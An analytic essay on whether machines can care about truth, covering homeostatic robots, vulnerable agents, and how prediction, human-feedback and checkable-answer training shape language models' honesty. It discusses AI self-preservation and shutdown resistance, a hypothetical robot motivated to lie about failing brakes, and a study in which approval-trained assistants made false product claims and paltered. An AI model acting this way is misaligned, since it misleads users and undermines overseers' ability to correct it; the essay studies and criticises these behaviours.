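The curious agents in Burda's experiments avoided dying because it sent them back to places they already knew. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would give machines a more direct reason to preserve themselves. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they complain that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They think a machine should have the goal of preserving itself, as organisms do, and that this might allow it to care about what it does and thinks.

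A robot can protect itself only if it can be damaged and can detect the damage, so Man and Damasio propose robots with soft bodies full of sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start repairs. Engineers would not have to foresee every danger, because the robot could find its own ways of staying intact. Man and Damasio expect that its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed." But the engineers would have supplied the basic goal of staying intact, and the robot would discover only subordinate goals, such as avoiding thorns.

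### A network that alters its own ability to learn

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out part of the idea with a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network adjusts its connections after each example, and its *learning rate* controls the size of the adjustments. If the rate is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, each new example can wipe out what the network learned from earlier ones.

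In Man and colleagues' network, taking in a digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate, and taking in one from 0 to 4 lowers it. They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink one or the other now and then to stay at the right level of alertness. In their example settings, the network faces a choice once every 100 digits.

1. It classifies the digit in front of it. From this it predicts whether the digit would raise or lower its learning rate by 0.0005, a tenth of the starting rate.
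2. It simulates training itself on the last 100 digits at the new rate, and checks how many of them it would then get right.
3. It does the same at its current rate.
4. It takes in the digit if the new rate gives better results, and otherwise leaves it.

The experimenters then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a nine and every picture of a 9 as a zero. The two digits' effects on the learning rate changed places too. For comparison, the experimenters trained one network with a constant learning rate and another whose rate wandered at random, and ran each kind 20 times.

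When the labels never changed, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate, and remained close at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 digits, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, which gets one digit in ten right, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also had the best average accuracy when calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, although its learning rate tended to stay high after the frequent swaps ended, which probably hurt its accuracy in the calm period that followed. Man and colleagues got similar results with pictures of clothing. They acknowledge that both sets of pictures are simple, and that they did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

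That last omission matters a great deal, because a network could run the same two simulations and adopt the better learning rate without waiting for a suitable digit. It would get the benefit of a flexible rate, and no input could harm it. The experiment shows that a flexible rate helps when the rules change quickly, but not that *needing* anything helps.

It is also unclear how vulnerable the network is. Man and colleagues write that a network that misidentifies a digit can be wrong about what the digit will do to it. But in their published outline of the program, the learning rate changes according to the label the network predicts, not the true label. If the network mistakes a 3 for a 7, its learning rate rises as it would for a real 7 it had identified correctly. If the full program works the same way, misreading a digit never makes the network wrong about the digit's effect on it.

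Like the curious agents, the network reverses the order in the biological account. It "drinks" whatever will make it more accurate, so accuracy is the goal and the learning rate is the means. Man and colleagues say that the object of the game is to keep playing, but nothing in the outline ends the game. Even a learning rate of zero would only stop the network from learning until it took in another high digit.

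### An agent with three needs

Mistakes are more dangerous for the agent that Solms and colleagues are developing. It moves around a simple virtual world and has to satisfy three competing needs with the resources it finds there. They admit that in many ways it resembles any program that learns to play a computer game, but they consider it special because it has so little information about itself.

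One part of the software keeps track of the true state of the world and of the agent's simulated body. It sends the agent only a limited set of readings, and the agent sends back only its actions. Solms and colleagues call this boundary a *Markov blanket*, a border that all influence between a system and its surroundings has to cross. The agent's body lies outside the blanket, so the agent has to infer how depleted it is, just as it has to infer where the supplies are.

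The agent uses these inferences to compare its needs with one another and with the opportunities nearby, then chooses a plan for meeting the most pressing one. While it carries out the plan, it checks what happens against what it expected and becomes more or less confident. Fixed routines take care of the other two needs in the meantime. Then it works out its priorities again. The program is deterministic, but the agent cannot foresee its own choices because it is uncertain about its body and the world. Solms and colleagues think that its feelings could consist in its changing confidence in its own survival.

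They contrast the agent with a language model, whose survival is not affected when it invents an answer. When their agent makes a wrong inference about how to meet a need, it "moves toward its own oblivion." The difference is real, but it applies only to beliefs that bear on one of the three needs. If the agent misjudged the colour of a wall that had nothing to do with its supplies, it would be no worse off, just as a person is usually no worse off for having a false belief about a comet.

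The agent can make serious mistakes even when its survival is at stake. Solms and colleagues predict that it would behave like the zebrafish that return to the place where they received cocaine, though they do not report having tested this. They expect the agent to be drawn to a place where it picks up signals that used to come with relief, even though the place no longer offers any. The agent would infer from the signals that it could meet a certain need there, and so would prioritize that need, perhaps over a more urgent one. It would give up only when the need had grown too large for the misleading signals to hide.

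Suppose a robot has learned that a blue lamp usually marks a charging point. It parks beside a blue lamp and estimates a 95 per cent chance that it is charging. In fact, someone has put the lamp there as a decoration. The robot's battery gauge is crude, so a falling reading is only three times as likely when the robot isn't charging as when it is. If the readings err independently, a robot that reasons perfectly will update its estimate like this:

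| Falling readings so far | Estimated chance that it is charging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 41% |

If the battery runs out after the second reading, the robot stops while still estimating that it is probably charging. It needs the truth to keep running and reasons correctly, but its information is poor.

A more accurate gauge would have saved it, but Solms and colleagues argue that bodies can't maintain very accurate gauges. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and has to keep track of roughly 70 kilograms of body, with around 30 trillion cells, through about 10 million sensory neurons. A simpler model also uses less energy, so greater accuracy helps a machine or an antelope meet its needs only up to a point.

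### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, expect much more from vulnerability. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), they argue in five steps that being vulnerable could lead a machine to understand the world better and eventually to care about others.

1. The agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the machinery that makes its decisions.
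2. It is mortal, meaning that it will drift into a state from which it cannot recover unless it keeps acting to prevent this. Most programs that learn by trial and error merely start again when they "die".
3. The best way to stay out of such states over a long period is to keep many options open.
4. To do that, the agent needs a good model of what causes what, including what affects the agent itself.
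5. Other agents can add to its options or take them away, so it has reason to understand them and to protect those it can rely on.

For the third step, they use a measure called *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If a robot has four possible moves and each reliably takes it to a different place, its empowerment over one move is two bits. If a broken wheel leaves it with only two places to go, it has one bit. A wrecked robot has none, since it stays wrecked whatever signals its processor sends. An agent that tries to preserve its empowerment will therefore avoid being destroyed or stuck in a corner, without separate instructions to do so.

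The fourth step comes closest to a concern for truth. Unlike a program whose camera never fails, a robot whose lens can get scratched has to consider whether a dark line is a crack in the road or a mark on the lens, so it has a practical reason to doubt its own representations. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that when such an agent keeps predicting trouble it cannot resolve, it would experience a kind of stress, which would signal that its model or plans need revising. This is more like a scientist's response to a failed prediction than anything the curious agents did. But the robot distrusts its lens because it might drive into a ditch, and it would have no such reason to reconsider a belief about a comet.

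To address how an agent might come to care about others, they cite simulations by other researchers. In one, an agent that sought as wide a range of future actions and situations as possible shared its world with a "pet". When the programmers included the pet's situation among the states whose variety the agent was trying to increase, the agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more, although nobody had told it to help.

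In another simulation, two agents each had to meet their own needs to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped only when the programmers made the partner's needs count towards its own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an agent's self can expand to include others. The result also counts against the more ambitious claim that care grows out of mortality, since these agents were already vulnerable and could see each other's trouble, but the programmers still had to add the concern. Similarly, giving a machine a body that can break may not be enough to make it care whether its beliefs are true when nothing depends on them.

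The argument as a whole remains untested. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe how programmers could build suitable simulations, for instance by making a robot's vision worsen as its energy runs low, but they have not shown an agent developing a better model of the world because it can die, and then coming to care for others as a result. They leave to future work the questions of what happens when vulnerable agents compete and whether caring for others benefits an agent. A fair test of the first step would compare mortal agents with otherwise identical ones that could not die, and see which coped better in a world new to both.

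### Whose needs they are

Engineers choose the needs of all these agents. In the 1980s Daniel Dennett told a story that makes it harder to believe that the needs therefore belong to the engineers. A man wants to see the twenty-fifth century, so he arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. He could put the capsule in a fixed building near water and sunlight, as a plant stays where it takes root. But somebody might build a motorway there, so he puts it inside a giant robot that can move like an animal.

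The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps make deals with other robots carrying other sleepers. The man can't give it orders while he is asleep, so he has to let it set its own goals along the way. Some of these may take a century to achieve. Another robot may even talk it into a project that destroys both it and the man.

Dennett argues that people are in the same position as the robot. Many philosophers would say that the robot has no purposes of its own, only those it gets from the sleeper. But on Richard Dawkins's view of evolution, bodies are survival machines for genes, much as the robot is for the man. If a purpose can't be one's own when it originally served something else, people have no purposes of their own either. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this comparison as too radical, even though the biology behind it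 was not controversial.

Dennett's argument was mainly about what gives thoughts their meaning, but it works at least as well for needs. An antelope's thirst is its own, even though it gets thirsty only because thirst helped its ancestors leave offspring. So the fact that engineers gave a robot its needs is not a good reason to deny that they are the robot's own. Dretske thought that such a machine's states could acquire a meaning of their own, but only after it had learned from experience. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which the learning stops and the meaning is settled.

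The comparison with genes removes one objection to artificial needs, but it doesn't show what would make a need the machine's own. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, suggest that the machine has to recognise itself as having goals and facing obstacles to them. They wrote a program that starts with no information about its goals, observes its own behaviour, and infers which goals would explain it. The program then interprets events by how they help or hinder those goals. They call the resulting concerns "cold" because the program has information about what matters to it without any feeling.

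Their requirement seems too strict for animals, since an antelope presumably needs water without thinking of itself as a creature with goals. The requirement also seems too weak to account for caring. A woman might read her old diaries and realise that she spent years acting as if she wanted to impress her father, without finding that she cares about impressing him now.

Another answer, from the biological account, is that a need belongs to a system if the system itself will fall apart when the need goes unmet. By this standard, the agent that Solms and colleagues are developing is a doubtful case. When it runs out of supplies, certain numbers in a simulation cross a limit, but the computer running the simulation is undamaged. A robot whose battery powers its own processor is a better candidate, because it runs on the energy it looks for.

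In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) treats a similar distinction as important for consciousness. He doubts that computation alone is sufficient for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Yet Solms and colleagues quote him as allowing that physical robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis", but not self-production. They report that he accepts that such robots would be "artificially alive" and conscious. Solms and colleagues have an interest in reading him this way, but a more independent discussion, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, also describes him as open to conscious AI that is in some relevant sense alive. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not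 be unique to living things. If so, engineers may be able to draw a list of requirements for artificial minds from a view that ties minds to life.

Heylighen thinks robots are a long way from meeting them. He describes a robot's body as hard, inert material that doesn't respond to most changes around it and needs only electricity to recharge its batteries. An organism depends on a huge network of hormones, cells and tissues that respond to small changes in the conditions it needs to survive. Unlike a starved antelope, a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and then carry on.

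This is a fair description of most robots, but some of the differences are matters of degree. A tardigrade, an animal less than a millimetre long, can dry out almost completely, stop its metabolism and revive years later when it gets wet, and nobody concludes that it has nothing at stake when it is active. Man and Damasio's soft robots would be more sensitive than metal ones. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* describes a hypothetical robot that makes some of its own parts, for instance by joining three components into a new leg. Unlike an organism, the robot does not renew itself at the level of cells and organs, but the essay questions why self-production must happen at several levels to be genuine. Heylighen is right that such a robot would have far less to maintain than a bacterium, but it is less clear why a machine has to be as fragile as a bacterium before anything can go badly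 for it.

Backups are a bigger problem. If engineers save a robot's program every night and can load it into a new body, a robot that falls off a cliff loses only a day's memories. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that sophisticated agency requires "mortal" computation, the kind that engineers cannot easily and perfectly copy to another machine. On this view, engineers who want to build a machine with something to lose would have to give up easy copying, one of the main advantages of computers.

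### What self-preservation would cost

A machine that tries to stay in existence may resist attempts to switch it off. Man and colleagues, who propose such machines, acknowledge the risk when they ask, "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" Man and Damasio propose empathy as a remedy. They would link a robot's feelings to those of the people around it, so that their pain would feel bad to the robot too, and they expect the robot to behave ethically as a result.

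The link would have to do more than inform the robot about people's feelings. A swindler can know very well what his victims feel, and the simulated agents that merely observed their partners' trouble did nothing about it. Even a robot that shared people's pain could relieve its own by avoiding them or blocking the signal. The robot would also have to weigh their pain against its own survival, and engineers would need to be confident about the result before they gave the robot any power.

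Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they suggest that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous. They also expect mortal agents to be careful about irreversible actions, because these close off future options. That caution would be valuable in a machine that controlled a dam. But nothing is more irreversible than shutdown for an agent that cannot count on anyone to restart it, so the same caution would make it especially careful to avoid being switched off.

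Capable machines do not inevitably acquire a drive to survive. *The Selfish Machine* argues that when people plan which AI systems to develop, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones, although systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger. If that is right, engineers who build in a need to survive are taking an avoidable risk. They may also be creating something that suffers. Solms and colleagues say that their agent's mistakes register as distressing feelings, and if they are right, such a machine suffers each time it learns from an error.

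Self-preservation can even work against truth. Suppose a delivery robot detects that its brakes are wearing out, and its owners scrap robots with bad brakes. If it is built to survive, it needs accurate information about the brakes so that it can drive more slowly downhill, but it also has a reason to report that they are fine. In Williams's terms, the need to survive would give it a motive for Accuracy but against Sincerity. Its owners could instead scrap any robot they caught lying, but that would give it a reason to be honest only about the faults they could check.

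## What training gives language models in place of survival

The delivery robot had a reason to lie about its brakes because its owners might scrap it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also tell people falsehoods, although nothing in a conversation can damage them or use up their supplies. Each runs on a *language model*, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that determine which text it produces. Developers set the weights through training, an automated process that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's score on some task. They change the task as training goes on.

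### Predicting text, pleasing people and passing tests

In the first stage of training, a language model usually receives part of a document and predicts the next word by giving each possible word a probability. Its penalty is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word the author actually wrote. The penalty is small when *q* is close to 1 and large when *q* is close to 0.

Suppose that nine in ten writers who name the capital of Australia write "Canberra" and one in ten writes "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in their documents reveals who will get it wrong. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.47 bits. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average penalty is higher, at 0.68 bits. Training on prediction therefore rewards accuracy about what people write. That usually requires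 a good deal of accuracy about the world too, because most writers get most capitals right.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's mathematical framework for studying such models defines facts without reference to the world. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is any statement that the relevant kind of document can contain. A model that learned from Wikipedia counts as *hallucinating*, or making things up, if it can produce a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The framework therefore counts Wikipedia's mistakes as facts and new discoveries as hallucinations. This describes fairly well what the model gets feedback about, though it would be a poor theory of truth.

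Developers then train the model on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ones. This rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Suppose raters give 6 points to an honest answer that a rash needs a doctor, and give a false reassurance 9 points if they believe it and 0 if they catch the mistake. If they catch it one time in five, the false answer averages 7.2 points. The honest answer scores higher on average only if they catch the mistake more than one time in three.

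Many developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out an attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Because a pleasing answer gets no extra reward, this training is more closely tied to truth than training on human approval is. But a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets full marks, and so does a program that passes its tests by a trick. Most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether an old friend is still angry, can't be checked this way.

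### Heylighen's case against inherent values

Heylighen agrees that training is a kind of selection. Technologies survive by being useful to people, and machine learning speeds this up by strengthening successful responses and weakening unsuccessful ones. He describes a model's choice of its next word as vicarious selection. A model completing "Killing innocent people is…" will favour "wrong", because it learned values as well as knowledge from the people whose writing it was trained on.

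He nevertheless calls these acquired preferences, and denies that the model has inherent values, for several reasons:

- A model produces answers for other people, whereas an organism produces its own parts.
- Its goals come from its users, and any goals it sets for itself are steps towards theirs.
- It does nothing to keep itself running. If the power failed, the staff of the data centre would have to deal with it.
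- A conversation leaves no mark on its weights. If a chatbot writes that a remark has upset it and the user deletes the conversation, no trace of the upset remains.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) likewise denies that language models are autonomous agents.

The point about deleted conversations is better evidence about feelings than about values. A man who can no longer form new memories forgets an insult within minutes, but he can still care about his children. The point about goals is weaker than it looks, because Dennett's sleeper gave his robot its goals and genes gave people many of theirs. There is still a real difference, since an organism's preferences help it survive and a model's do not. But this shows that models lack inherent values only if valuing requires self-maintenance, and the Vulcan astronomer and the hunger striker give us reason to doubt that it does.

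Heylighen also says that nothing in a model's training would give it a desire for power or survival. Yet *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to shut them down, sometimes by extreme measures. A model might resist because it cannot finish its task once it is shut down. In that case, the resistance should disappear when the task is done or if another copy of the model will take over. The model could also be imitating the many stories it has learned from in which people and machines fight for their lives. Its resistance should then depend on how closely the test resembles such a story. Neither explanation requires a need to survive, but both suggest that Heylighen is too confident that a system without this need will not behave as if it had one.

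### Functions without ancestors

Functions acquired through selection might give models a standard of correctness even if the models have nothing to lose. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a pattern of weights has the function of doing whatever reduced the model's errors during training, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in the direction that a calculation predicts will help, and the paper acknowledges that this difference is important.

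Over many rounds of training, later adjustments tend to undo changes to a model's weights that don't help, so the changes that remain are there largely because of their effects. A critic could say that a weight changes because of what a calculation predicts, and not because of anything it has done. It's not obvious why this should matter, since hearts have their function because pumping helped them persist, however the first heart arose.

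A thing can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but we wouldn't say the leak is *for* poisoning people. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, still follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting learning from feedback as a source of functions. Like natural selection, such learning can build complex systems that produce the same result in varied conditions, which a leak cannot do.

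Even if training creates functions, it may be unclear what they are. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that they could depend on the designers' intentions, on whatever counts as survival for an AI system, or on the goals of the people and the system taken together. The book doesn't choose among these options. Suppose a shopping assistant flatters a customer into buying the wrong phone, and customers like the assistant so much that the company keeps it in service. The assistant is fulfilling its function if that function depends on survival, but it has failed if its function depends on what it and the customer are jointly trying to do.

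The words a model produces are easier to assess. Millikan's theory gives functions to words as well as to mental states, and the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has applied it to language models to argue that their words can be about things in the world and can be true or false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if he is right, this doesn't show that the models have mental states. The reply seems fair. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false in a chatbot's answer, as it would be on a misprinted map, and the map has no beliefs. The argument from functions therefore supports the claim that a model's words, and perhaps some of its internal states, can be correct or incorrect, but it doesn't show that the model cares about being correct.

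### Butlin's account of goals

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin thinks a system acquires goals only if its learning takes account of how its current output can make later success possible. He compares two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to label photographs by guessing a label and then seeing the correct one. Its guess never affected which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, and each of its moves changed what it saw next. It could learn to make a move that earned no points immediately but led to a high score later. Butlin counts DQN as an agent and AlexNet as a tool with a function.

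DQN estimates the total future reward, Q, of each action *a* in each situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is the weight it gives to reward one step later.

Suppose a program that gives medical advice earns 10 points for a correct diagnosis. Guessing immediately earns it 5 points on average. If it asks about the patient's symptoms first, it always gets the diagnosis right, but asking itself earns no points. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let the program correct each estimate in full.

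1. The program happens to ask a question, then makes the diagnosis and earns 10. Its estimate for diagnosing after a question rises to 10. Its estimate for asking is still zero.
2. The next time it asks, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so it now values asking at 9.
3. Guessing at once is worth about 5, so from then on it asks.

The program now gathers information because information leads to correct diagnoses. This is at least as close to an instrumental concern for truth as the antelope's search for water is, even though the program has no needs. By contrast, a model that had only learned to predict text would ask about symptoms roughly as often as the doctors in its documents do. During training, its predictions never affected which word came next. Butlin concludes that such models are not agents, even when people use them to write whole pages.

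Chatbots also trained on human approval are a harder case. If people rate each answer separately, the model may resemble a gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says this generally isn't enough for agency, because the gambler's choice doesn't change the situation he faces next. But according to the Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he counted such chatbots as agents in 2024, with some reservations. Each word changes the text the next word must follow, so training can favour an opening sentence for what it makes possible later in the answer. Training doesn't usually take account of the rest of the conversation.

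On Butlin's view, a system whose learning has stopped can still be an agent, since its past learning explains what it does now. This answers Heylighen's point about fixed weights, but it also means that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. If engineers trained one game-playing program to copy every move of another that had learned by reward, the copy would have no goals, even if it played just as well. Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Those who find this hard to believe can look for goals in how a system chooses as well as how it learned. Butlin (2023) himself argues that some systems that learn by reward may act for reasons.

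### Goals that nobody cares about

Having a goal may not be enough for caring. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, although he sees nothing good in doing so. Another man might correct every false sentence he comes across, and also see nothing good in doing so. His goal concerns truth, and he pursues it for no further purpose. But he doesn't seem to care about truth any more than the first man cares about radios.

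Butlin uses Quinn's example to separate goals from desires. According to the Sorbonne slides, he thinks desires must guide reasoning about what to do, and that a being must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town in which a language model decides what each of 25 characters will do. One character, whose goal was to give a Valentine's Day party, invited guests and organised the event. Butlin doubts that the characters have desires because, although they reflect on their memories, their goals stay as the designers wrote them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini reply that agents like these plausibly have desires on most leading theories of the mind, and that critics have to justify any further requirement.

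Butlin's requirement of fit seems right for a final concern for truth. A scientist who cares about truth will give up a theory, a plan or part of her reputation when it conflicts with the truth, whereas the man who corrects sentences makes no such sacrifices. Butlin gives frustration as one example of how desires come to fit together, and frustration may involve feeling. But the requirement itself includes neither feeling nor survival, so a machine could in principle meet it.

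### The charge of indifference

In his essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to convey the truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

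Hicks and his colleagues were largely right about prediction, as the example of Canberra suggests. But the aim of a process doesn't determine the aims of what it produces. Natural selection, for example, is indifferent to truth but produced scientists, who try to find it. Training on checkable answers, which became widespread after their paper, also makes it harder to call a model's training wholly indifferent to truth.

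Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, make the stronger claim that people can speak truthfully because their mortal existence is at stake in what they say, whereas AI risks nothing. Solms makes a similar contrast between his agent and a language model, and Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn. But people can be honest without risking anything. When a witness testifies against a gangster, her honesty is more admirable because it takes courage, but she is no more honest than when she tells a stranger the time.

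A chatbot's claim to care about truth is weak evidence that it does, because it learned to write from people who make such claims. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses arguments of this kind, which use a model's training to explain away apparent evidence of a mind. These arguments can show that a model's words are weak evidence, but not that the model doesn't care about truth. Similarly, a child who learned to say "honesty matters" from her parents may also believe it.

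### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for evidence in how a model's claims relate to its own estimates of what is true. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a statement, and let *y* be 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their *Bullshit Index* is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. The table shows three imaginary models that give the same probabilities to four statements.

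| | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere model says | true | true | false | false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying model says | false | false | true | true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent model says | true | false | false | true | 0 | 1 |

The liar scores as low as the sincere model because its claims depend just as closely on what it takes to be true, as Frankfurt's distinction requires. The index can't score a model that says "true" every time, because there would be no correlation to calculate, even though such a model would be about as indifferent to the truth as possible.

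Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them to satisfy users. In a simulated shop, the assistant had information about three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The experimenters varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that this product had the feature.

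| What the assistant knew | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the information the assistant had and the claims it made fell from 0.58 to 0.27. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it, which in Williams's terms is a greater loss of Sincerity than of Accuracy.

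Customers gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of the assistant's answers after it was trained. Their satisfaction rose as its honesty fell, although Heylighen argues that answers must typically be both correct and morally acceptable to satisfy users. The assistant also did more *paltering*, which is misleading people with statements that are literally true, as when a salesman mentions a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. Each case of paltering harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

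The effect may be weaker in settings other than the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, Liang and colleagues found that paltering and the other kinds of misleading language they counted rose by only about 8 to 10 per cent. They used a language model to do the counting. Its labels usually matched the majority view of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another. The two Llama models are also much smaller than the ones companies now sell, though large models can have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because its responses were too flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

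One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang and colleagues asked raters for their opinion only after showing them a simulation of what would happen once the customer followed the advice. A customer who has discovered that her new phone lacks the feature she wanted can judge the assistant's honesty better than one who has just been told the phone has it.

A low score on the index would not show that a model cares about truth. A thermometer would also score close to zero, because its display depends almost perfectly on its reading. The experiment is evidence that a model can retain some accurate information while losing its tendency to report it. It shows that training can produce indifference to truth, but not whether different training could produce concern for it.

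### What a model represents

Liang and colleagues estimated what a model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those answers are also outputs, so the researchers were comparing two ways of answering. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small program to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity while it processed them. The program was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

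Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that programs of this kind often failed on statements containing the word "not". The programs may have detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence is. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark produced stronger evidence with models from the Llama 2 family. They found a pattern of activity that differed between true and false statements, and when they altered it, the model treated false statements as true.

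These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. They are evidence of accuracy, and perhaps of a little more, because altering the pattern changed what the model did next. On Millikan's theory, an internal state whose function was to guide answers according to what is true could itself be mistaken. But a system can separate true statements from false ones without preferring either, as a library separates fiction from non-fiction.

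### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models would make things up even if their training data contained no errors. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and it gave a wrong date each time. A model can learn to form plurals from many examples because plurals follow general patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays.

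How often a model gets such facts wrong depends on how many of them it has hardly seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to use the number of things that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen a fifth of the species on her list only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues adapt this reasoning to show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned to predict text will probably get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

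A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it couldn't get by admitting ignorance. Developers who want their models to rank highly will therefore prefer models that guess.

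Their remedy is to state a threshold, *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model with less confidence than that does better to abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (lose 1) | *t* = 0.75 (lose 3) | *t* = 0.9 (lose 9) |
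|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

To do well under this rule, a model must be *calibrated*, at least near the threshold. A calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Training to predict text encourages calibration, because the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word occurs. Later training can damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after learning to predict text, but noticeably less so after further training.

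Kalai's rule would give a model a reason to be accurate about what it doesn't know, which is a step towards an instrumental concern for truth. But once the model abstained, it would get zero points and have no further reason to find the answer, whereas a person who wanted the answer would look it up.

### Two ways to design for truth

Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants its models to have something like the scientist's concern for truth. In 2026 the company published a constitution that describes the character and values it hopes Claude will have, and it also uses this document in training. The constitution says Claude should care about the truth whatever it turns out to be, examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, admit uncertainty, and be willing to tell people what they may not want to hear.

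This describes a final concern for truth more explicitly than any of the training tasks do, but describing a character doesn't give a model that character. Anthropic has to judge whether the model's answers fit the constitution, and a model could learn to satisfy the judges, as the shopping assistant learned to satisfy customers. The danger is greatest where the judges can't tell real open-mindedness from a good imitation.

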